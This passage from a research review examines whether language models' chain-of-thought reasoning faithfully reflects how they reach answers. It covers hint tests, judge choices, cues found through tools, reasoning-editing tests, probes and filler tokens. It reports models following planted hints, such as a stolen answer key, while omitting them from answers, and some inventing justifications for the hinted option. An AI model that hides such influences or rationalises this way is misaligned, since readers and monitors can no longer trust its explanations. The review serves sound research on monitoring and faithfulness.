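Young also searched the thinking text and the answer text separately for keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized". On average across the 12 models, the keywords appeared in 87.5 per cent of thinking texts but only 28.6 per cent of answer texts. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and then systematically suppress mention of it in the answer text.

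The companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) sorts 10,506 switches by where the keywords appeared. This slightly larger set includes the reordering hint.

| | In the answer text | Not in the answer text |
|---|---|---|
| In the thinking text | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Not in the thinking text | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A reader who saw only the answer text would therefore have missed the hint in more than half of the cases where the thinking text contained a keyword for it. Even with both texts, the reader would have found no keyword in 11.8 per cent of cases.

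A simpler explanation than suppression is that the answers were short. An appendix to *Lie to Me* shows that the system prompt told every model to think step by step and then give its final answer "as a single letter", which leaves no room to mention a professor or an answer key. In the more than 60 cases that Young read closely, the most common pattern was an answer with only the letter. GPT-OSS-120B did this in 447 of 452 cases with a grader hint, although a table in the same paper gives the total as 422.

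The differences between models also fit this account.

| Model | Keyword in thinking text | Keyword in answer text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in most of their answers, and the answers that Young quotes from these two models contain explanations. On a question about press freedom, both GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 referred to the unauthorised answer key in their thinking text. GPT-OSS-120B then answered "B", while DeepSeek-R1 wrote a short explanation that cited the key.

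Models were more open in their answers about sycophancy hints than about other hints, and the keywords appeared in both texts in 58.8 per cent of sycophancy cases. This does not necessarily contradict the simpler account, because it may only reflect which models followed the professor. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 328 questions and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale on 82. Four of the models that usually left hints out of their answers also left out the sycophancy hint in 91 to 98 per cent of cases, so they were no more open about the professor than about other hints.

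The keyword search probably exaggerates the gap as well. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", are common in ordinary reasoning, and a thinking text thousands of tokens long is much more likely to contain one than a single-letter answer.

In some rarer cases, the answer text is misleading. Step-3.5-Flash once attributed its choice to "the given information" when the prompt had described a stolen answer key. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text supported option B, but its answer text supported the hinted option D on the grounds that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits on the catheter. According to Young, this argument did not appear in the thinking text. Young does not report how often such cases occurred, so they cannot be used to explain a gap of 59 percentage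 points.

The 28.6 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on how often a model wrote anything besides the letter. To test for suppression, a researcher could ask for an explanation in the answer text and count only the responses that include one. A user who sees only the answer text doesn't learn about the hint in either case, but an explanation that argues for D with invented reasons is more misleading than a letter alone.

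### How the judge changes the result

The acknowledgment rate also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switches in three ways. A set of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4 per cent of them. A two-stage pipeline, which used the patterns first and then referred unmatched cases to a panel of three language models, found one in 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 69.7 per cent. (The paper's breakdown by hint type implies about 82 per cent for the patterns alone, so the 74.4 per cent may be wrong.)

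| Hint | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |

Models acknowledged sycophancy hints more often than any other kind by the pipeline's count, but less often than any other kind except consistency hints by Claude's. In 883 sycophancy cases, the pipeline found an acknowledgment and Claude did not. The reverse happened in only two.

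The patterns match any mention of the hint, while Claude had instructions to accept only explanations that relied on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested £52, and that it has checked the price and also gets £52. The pipeline counts this as an acknowledgment because it mentions the professor. Claude rejects it because it presents the answer as the result of an independent check.

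Young considers both standards defensible. The looser one measures whether a reader could learn from the explanation that the hint was there. The stricter one is closer to faithfulness, because a model can mention a hint and still misdescribe its effect. A model that answered £54 without the professor's hint and £52 with it probably did not reach £52 independently, even if its explanation says it did.

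Claude was more lenient than the panel on metadata hints. It accepted one response that only called an option consistent with the "expected format", taking this as an indirect reference to the answer key. Claude also received more of each thinking text, up to 8,000 characters taken from the beginning and the end. The panel received at most 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, and most of the models typically wrote more than that.

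The choice of judge can change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by the pipeline's count, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh by Claude's, at 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These results contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the relative rankings were stable.

There are three published rates for how often DeepSeek-R1 mentions the hints: 39 per cent in the 2025 study, 74.8 per cent as judged by Claude and 94.8 per cent as judged by the pipeline. The 2025 study also used less explicit hints and possibly an earlier version of the model, so the figures do not show that DeepSeek-R1 improved. Young had no human labels to check the judges against, so we don't know how often each was right.

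### Newer models

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) ran a simple hint test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 GPQA questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, and put a wrong answer in a tag next to each question.

To correct for ordinary variation, they measured how often each model chose the same wrong option without the hint:

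excess = share of questions on which the model follows the hint without mentioning it − share on which it chooses that option with no hint

For example, if a model follows the hint without mentioning it on 30 per cent of questions, but would choose the hinted option on 5 per cent anyway, the excess is 0.25. The actual values ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. These are shares of all questions, so they are not comparable with Young's rates, which are shares of switched cases only.

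All 11 models followed the hint more often than chance would explain, but how often a model followed it did not predict how often it left the hint out of its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but was in the middle of the range for omitting it. GPT-5.5 had the highest omission rate but followed the hint only moderately often. With only 60 questions per model, small differences between models could be due to chance.

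### Cues that arrive outside the question

In these tests the hint is in the prompt, usually as a direct statement. A model that can search a user's emails or notes may find a cue there instead. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested whether this difference affects what models disclose in their reasoning. Their tasks were not multiple-choice. In one, 15 models with published weights gave a view on a county vote about resettling refugees, after seeing information that showed whether the user was liberal or conservative.

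The researchers put the information either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. They also presented it either as a summary that stated the preference directly or as raw material, such as the emails themselves, from which the model had to infer the preference. The set contained 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without.

They counted how often the answer followed the preference, and how often the reasoning in those cases recorded a decision to fit the answer to it. This standard is stricter than mentioning the cue. From these two rates they calculated how often a model adopted the preference without recording the decision:

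unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the hint, and the reasoning includes the decision to follow it in 60 per cent of those cases, then 20 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2) follow the hint without that decision appearing in the reasoning.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The 11 models that Gema and colleagues checked could each identify the preference more than 80 per cent of the time, so difficulty in understanding the material does not fully explain this gap. The gap also remained when the researchers compared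 cues that the models had rated as about equally clear.

Asking models to disclose what influenced their answers did not reliably help. The rate at which models followed a cue without mentioning it differed between cues from tools and cues in user messages. Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because they more often followed cues in the user's message without mentioning them. Telling the models that a system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

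A second judge gave higher rates of recorded decisions for every model but found the same differences between conditions. The tool calls were part of a prepared transcript, so the models did not choose them. The results may also not apply to multiple-choice questions, but they suggest that a hint test with the cue in the user's message can overestimate how often a model would disclose something it found in a document.

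### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

The main objection to the hint test comes from Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. *A Removal Based Approach* also uses the word "incompleteness" for what models do on this task.

In Zaman and Srivastava's tests with three small models, at least 80 per cent of the explanations for switched answers did not acknowledge the hint. Many of these explanations passed other tests of faithfulness, which replace the reasoning with dots or make the model unlearn a step. Zaman and Srivastava also took reasoning that a model had written for a question with a professor hint, but which never mentioned the professor, and placed it after the same question without the hint. This made the model assign a higher probability to the hinted option, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence.

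That result is evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer. It does not show that the reasoning accurately described how the model reached £52, since an argument written to reach £52 could also make that answer more probable when the model reads it without the hint.

Their other argument rests on repeated sampling. If an explanation omits the hint only because it is a condensed account, another attempt might include it. They therefore defined faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k explanations acknowledges the hint. Let n be the number of samples that switched to the hinted option and c the number of those that acknowledge it. Then

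faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that all k explanations come from those that omit the hint.

Suppose 16 samples switched and 2 of them acknowledged the hint. There are C(14, 4) = 1,001 ways to choose four explanations that all omit it, and C(16, 4) = 1,820 ways to choose any four. So faithful@4 = 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. In the experiment, the researchers generated 128 samples for each question and left out questions on which fewer than 32 samples switched.

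The results depended on the type of hint. With a professor hint, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. Extra samples made little difference in these models when the hint was an answer in metadata or black squares marking the hinted option. In the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, scores rose with extra samples for all three hints.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under professor hints is incompleteness. They say that if models were only occasionally faithful by chance, the scores should grow similarly for every hint, differing at most in their starting points.

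However, different acknowledgment rates in single samples could produce both the steep curve and the flat ones. On a set of school science questions, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 246 of 1,427 switched cases (17 per cent) and the metadata in 10 of 2,282 (0.4 per cent). If every sample had those probabilities, 16 samples would include at least one acknowledgment 95 per cent of the time for the professor and 7 per cent for the metadata. The rise in faithful@k therefore doesn't show whether the other explanations were incomplete accounts or rationalisations.

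The judge's errors can also add up as k grows. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with their own labels on 100 cases. Only 36 per cent of the acknowledgments it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. These figures imply that it wrongly reported an acknowledgment in about 11 per cent of the cases without one. If such errors were independent, the judge would have an 84 per cent chance of making at least one false report across 16 explanations that all omitted the hint. The flat curves suggest that it rarely made this mistake with the other hints, but it may have done so more often with the professor hint, because a model can mention the professor without admitting any influence. The judge also missed real acknowledgments, so the true scores could be higher or lower.

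Even if the omissions only make explanations incomplete, they still matter because a user normally sees one response. In the example with 16 samples, a single response has a 2 in 16 chance of acknowledging the hint, so faithful@1 is 0.125. In the other seven cases out of eight, the user reads an argument for the hinted option with no sign that a hint prompted it. In a similar reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

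## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

An explanation that omits a hint may still contain reasoning that led the model to its answer. To test this, researchers edit or remove the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### Five tests on one question

Suppose a model answers the coat question by writing "25% off £80 leaves £60. 10% off £60 leaves £54" and then choosing B. The other options are £52 (A), £56 (C) and £60 (D).

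In the simplest test, the researcher cuts the reasoning short by deleting the second sentence, then asks for a letter straight away. If the model still chooses B, it didn't need to write that sentence, either because it had already settled on B or because it can take 10 per cent off £60 without writing anything down. If it switches to D, the missing sentence made a difference, but the model may have chosen D only because £60 was now the last price in the text. *CRoS* (2026) raises a related objection, that cutting removes information along with the reasoning, so the test mixes their effects.

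Another test inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning, such as "25% off £80 leaves £64", and lets the model continue. A model that builds on the written text would get £57.60 and probably choose the nearest option, £56. If it writes that £64 should be £60 and goes on to £54, it has read and corrected the mistake. If it reaches £54 without any correction, its answer did not depend on the written £64.

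Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether its exact wording matters. A second model might rewrite it as "A quarter off brings the coat to £60, and a tenth off that brings it to £54." If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader could not see. If accuracy stays the same, either the meaning was enough or the model did not need the text.

The filler test replaces the reasoning with meaningless text, such as a row of dots. Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute, but no information about the question. If the model answers more accurately with dots than with no text, it can do useful computation that readers can't see in the text.

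These four tests leave the model's knowledge intact, so it may be able to work out whatever the researcher deleted. In the fifth test, the researcher instead changes the model by training it to make "10% off £60 leaves £54" less probable, then asks for the answer with no written reasoning. If the model no longer chooses B, its direct answer probably depended on what that step describes. If it still chooses B, it may have another way of reaching £54, the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the step may never have played a part.

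### Results from 2023

Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran the first four tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* on an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, which averaged four sentences each.

For the cutting test, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the reasoning remained, and used the area above the curve as the score. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, wherever they cut. They scored the mistake test the same way.

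| Benchmark | Score, reasoning cut | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
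| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60 per cent of the AQuA questions but on less than 10 per cent of those in the three science sets. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

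Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, and replacing it with filler text did not improve accuracy. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation explained the benefit of reasoning.

They also compared models of different sizes by checking how often the answer was the same with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the answer changed less often when the model was larger or the problem was easier. The researchers concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. Their test measured how much the answer depended on the written reasoning, and they acknowledged that they had no separate way to observe the model's real process.

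### Is the score accuracy in disguise?

On ARC Easy, the model was right 96 per cent of the time both with and without reasoning. It must therefore have been right both times on at least 92 per cent of the questions:

0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.92

On one benchmark, the written reasoning could have changed the model's answer on at most 8 per cent of questions, however closely the model followed it. The accuracies on AQuA imply no such limit, so accuracy alone explains some of the difference between the two benchmarks.

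*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison of model sizes with three other model families. Larger Llama 2 models also kept their answers more often. The smallest Pythia models did too, but mainly because they favoured the same letter whatever the question.

To correct for a model's habit of choosing the same letter, the researchers shuffled the options and measured how often it did so. They then divided the share of answers that stayed the same with reasoning by the share of letters that stayed the same after shuffling. A small model that keeps its answer on 90 per cent of questions and its letter on 90 per cent would score 1. A capable model that keeps its answer on 80 per cent but its letter on only 25 per cent would score 3.2, so the correction makes it look much less faithful than the small one.

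Accuracy explained 74 per cent of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74), which led Bentham and colleagues to doubt that this score measures faithfulness. Their objection applies mainly to the corrected score, because accuracy explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in the uncorrected one. However, the uncorrected score mixes a model's reliance on its reasoning with its preference for certain answer letters.

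The researchers also suggest that larger models may already store in their weights the knowledge that the written reasoning contains. Such a model could compound the two discounts internally, give the same answer with or without the written reasoning, and still describe its method accurately. If removing the reasoning doesn't change the answer, then, the reasoning was unnecessary but may still be accurate.

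Not all newer faithfulness scores track accuracy. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures how much each step depends on earlier text other than the steps that logically support it. This unfaithfulness score rose with the model's uncertainty but was only weakly or inconsistently linked to correctness. Cutting the reasoning short is a poor way to detect unfaithfulness by itself. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on five sets of Qwen3 reasoning chains labelled for faithfulness. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.505 to 0.722, where guessing would give 0.5.

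### When the edit distorts the result

An inserted sentence may have little effect because the model would never have written it. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of editing a model's reasoning in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences against blackmail, and sentences taken from other chains of thought, had almost no effect. Effects were larger when the model itself generated a sentence with the intended meaning at that point in its reasoning. A test that inserts text from elsewhere may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

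Other edits have a large effect because the model follows the conclusion stated in the text, not the steps leading to it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) kept every step correct but changed the final sentence to state a wrong answer, and models from two families mostly gave that answer. In the coat example, such a model would read the correct working to £54, then "The answer is £52", and choose A.

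*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) also found that four Qwen3 models, answering questions about a set of documents, depended more on the answer stated in their reasoning than on individual steps. On HotpotQA, replacing the correct answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant document spoiled 40 to 58 per cent of the answers, while deleting a step spoiled only 5 to 11 per cent. Rewording the reasoning spoiled 1 to 3 per cent, so editing the text does not in itself explain the difference. These were not multiple-choice questions, but a model answering one could similarly copy the option named at the end of its chain of thought.

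### Removing a step from the model

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fifth test because models can recover deleted text from their own knowledge. The researchers used four small models and up to 250 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. For each reasoning step, they trained the original model to make that step less probable and then asked for a direct answer. They counted a chain as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changed the answer.

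To check for wider damage, the altered models were tested on 20 other questions from the same dataset. In the two Llama models and Mistral, between 94.8 and 98.3 per cent of those answers stayed the same, and accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. Small side effects could still add up, because one changed answer is enough to count a chain as faithful. If each round of unlearning had a 3 per cent chance of accidentally changing an answer, a five-step chain would have a 14 per cent chance of being counted as faithful by accident.

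Tutek and colleagues often managed to change the model's answer. They treat their result as a lower bound on how often the reasoning is faithful, because a faithful chain can fail the test if the model has another way to reach its answer. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. It therefore leaves out questions where writing the reasoning changed the answer. Passing the test shows that a step matches the knowledge behind the direct answer, but not that the written words produced that answer.

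### Reasoning that continues after the answer is available

A model may have an answer and go on writing as if it were still deciding. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They looked for it in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B, on GPQA Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final letter in three ways:

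- A probe read the model's internal activations up to that point. It combined many tokens, because probes that read only one did little better than chance.
- The researchers stopped the reasoning and made the model give a letter.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or "N/A" if it indicated none.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while Gemini could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

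To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning, then averaged the differences between the curves' slopes at regular intervals. For example, if a probe's accuracy rises from 85 to 95 per cent while Gemini's rises from 35 to 95 per cent, and the length of the reasoning is set to 1, the average slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, and the gap is 0.50.

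| Model and benchmark | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answer compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the two methods improved at the same rate, not that they were equally accurate. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of Gemini throughout, the measure would still be zero. DeepSeek-R1's value of 0.012 on GPQA Diamond therefore shows that the text and the internal signal developed together, but not that the text contained everything. GPT-OSS had a sizeable gap on the same questions.

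Much of the reasoning was also unnecessary for accuracy. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent and took the probe's answer, they kept 97 per cent of the model's original performance and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, they kept the same share of performance with half the tokens by using a threshold of 80 per cent.

On MMLU, the probe's accuracy varied with model size. The probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer early in the reasoning, but for a version with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Results for the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar to one another. The smaller versions are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, so they differ from R1 in more than size.

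### Does backtracking reflect real doubt?

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, or that they have just noticed something. DeepSeek-R1 did this less often when the probe showed little doubt, which suggests that these phrases are not just for show. In 215 of its 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0 per cent of the steps in those responses and 4.5 per cent in the rest.

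*Reasoning Theater* states in its abstract that reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Its figures support only the weaker claim that reconsiderations are about twice as common when the probe is less confident. It is also unclear whether the text or the probe's prediction changes first. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the text seemed to change before the probe's prediction did, and the results depended heavily on how many steps the researchers allowed between the two events.

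### An early answer may not be a decision

A confident early prediction can be wrong about the outcome, as one of the paper's examples shows. In it, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted, with 90 per cent confidence, an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Someone who took the early prediction as the model's decision would have dismissed the reasoning that corrected it.

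In arithmetic, a model can also represent information needed for the answer before it consistently favours the correct one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the carried digits in a sum during the reasoning, but the model's favoured answer kept changing and usually became stably correct only near the end.

A probe may also pick up the option the model is about to mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on Qwen3.5 4B just before the model first named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. The probes identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent by chance. They identified the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6 per cent.

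However, Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU with a reasoning model, Qwen3 8B. The probes detected the final answer much more strongly than the next option mentioned. This setting is closer to that of *Reasoning Theater*, and the result supports that paper's interpretation of the probes. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

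Forced answers avoid this problem because the model gives the letter itself. But an early guess can match the final answer simply because both are right. If a model's first guess is right on 85 per cent of questions and its final answer on 93 per cent, the two must agree on at least 78 per cent. That agreement shows that the model could have answered without most of the text, but not that its answer was already fixed.

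The comparison of benchmarks has a similar limitation. MMLU mainly tests recall and GPQA Diamond often requires several inferences, so the results could differ as much because of the kind of question as because of its difficulty. The addition problems from 2023 are a cleaner test because only the size of the sum varied, and the models relied more on their written reasoning for the harder problems.

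### Harder questions and reliance on reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often an error inserted into a model's reasoning led to a wrong answer. They used questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K arithmetic, 22.3 per cent on MMLU and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent.

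The edits on GSM8K changed numbers or operations, while those on the other datasets were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of edit on both kinds of task. They attribute almost all of the variation they could explain to difficulty, but their results for multi-step arithmetic suggest that the kind of edit matters too. On those problems, altered numbers carried through to the answer in 64.5 per cent of cases, compared with no more than about 24 per cent for false statements.

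Across 29 MMLU subjects with the same format and kinds of edit, the rate ranged from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for global facts. Questions about global facts require little reasoning, so the high rate there is weaker evidence that the model was working through the steps. It may instead show how easily a false statement changes the answer when the model has little knowledge of the correct one.

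On easy questions, the model usually answers correctly but may not have needed the written reasoning. The reasoning is more likely to have shaped the answer on hard questions, where the answer is also more likely to be wrong. Jia and Mu see this as a problem for monitoring because the error may spread before anyone can intervene. Someone reading the finished response, though, can trace an error more easily when it spreads through the text than when it never appears there.

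The choice of model matters as well as the difficulty of the question. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) stopped three newer models after each sentence of their reasoning to find the sentence that raised confidence the most. On average, it came near the middle. In Gemma 4 26B, it often came after 13 to 23 per cent of the text, compared with 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS 20B, and its position depended more on the model than on the task. The study excluded questions that a model could answer without reasoning, so these figures do not show how often reasoning was needed.

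Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before that sentence, and in 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. They describe the later reasoning as having little or no influence. But when they changed half of the later numbers, 28 per cent of the answers changed, so the later text still had some effect.

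### Parallel routes to an answer

The most common explanation for these results is that a model processes a question in several ways at once. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on internal mechanisms, describes evidence that models try to solve a problem directly while also following the written steps, and that the two processes converge in the later layers.

A simple calculation shows how a second route would affect the tests. Let w be the probability that the written steps lead to the right answer, and d the probability that a direct route does. If the routes are independent and either one is enough, then

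P(correct) = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − d)

Suppose the written route gives the right answer with probability w = 0.9. On an easy question, where the model would be right without the text with probability d = 0.9, removing the text cuts accuracy from 99 to 90 per cent. On a hard question with d = 0.3, removing it cuts accuracy from 93 to 30 per cent. The written route works equally well in both cases, so a small effect from deleting the text doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning.

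Barez and colleagues cite a case where researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined features that calculate sums with others that work like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In another example Barez and colleagues describe, a model wrote 16 for the length of a triangle's side and later used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Some calculation outside the written steps must have supplied the 13.

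Models can answer most problems in a dataset correctly while writing useless reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems paired with reasoning taken from unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid chain of thought for the problem they were given, yet they correctly answered 82 per cent of problems of familiar kinds.

The evidence for parallel routes is good in the few cases researchers have traced, but tracing is slow and covers one example at a time. These cases do not show how often a second route decides the answer to ordinary multiple-choice questions.

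### Newer models can use filler

The 2023 filler result no longer holds for many models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, improved from 31 to 46 per cent with its written reasoning suppressed.

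The researchers also showed that DeepSeek V3 used what it had computed at the dots, although a reader could not see that computation in the text. They replaced the stored activations at those positions with those from another problem that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 34.7 per cent of cases. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4 per cent of all cases, but that answer typically rose from 236th to 15th in its ranking of possible tokens.

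Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic without written reasoning, before and after adding a count from 1 to 100.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
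| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 calls for caution because the paper's abstract gives 13 points as the largest improvement. The model's provider also does not let users insert text at the start of a reply, which may have affected which responses the researchers could count. GPT-5.5's scores without filler are more striking, because a model that can multiply four-digit numbers without writing anything down does not need written steps to apply two discounts to the price of a coat.

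Baherwani and colleagues report that written reasoning still helps these models far more than filler does. But on a longer problem, a model that can do simple steps internally might calculate that 25% off £80 leaves £60 without writing it down. Tests that edit the written steps would then miss that calculation.

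## How useful is an imperfect explanation, and can training improve it?

An explanation that had little effect on a model's answer may still be useful if it helps readers predict the model's other answers. Researchers have used this idea to measure how useful explanations are.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Suppose a model has answered £52 to the coat question, and an observer has to predict its answer about a £200 jacket reduced by 20 per cent and then by 10 per cent. From the £52 alone, the observer might assume a careless slip and predict the correct price, £144. Given the explanation "25% and 10% make 35%", the observer has reason to predict £140 instead, because the same method would take 30 per cent off the jacket.

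Simulatability gain is the difference that explanations make to an observer's accuracy over many such questions:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

If an observer predicts 70 per cent of the model's answers without explanations and 78 per cent with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. The 78 per cent would be misleading by itself, since the observer could predict most of those answers anyway. The largest possible gain here is 30 points, so researchers also give the gain as a share of that maximum:

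normalised gain = (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.27

Both are net figures. On 100 questions, the explanations might have corrected 8 predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 20 and spoiled 12.

### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the gain for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned seven existing datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or which group of people a car should hit.

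The result depends heavily on the choice of related questions. If a related question is too different from the original, the observer has to guess what the model knows as well as how it reasons. Some earlier tests inserted random words or had a language model edit the question, which could describe a patient whose details made no medical sense. Mayne and colleagues instead paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. For the car dilemmas, they paired scenarios of the same type with different characters. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and five language models as observers.

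The table shows seven of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

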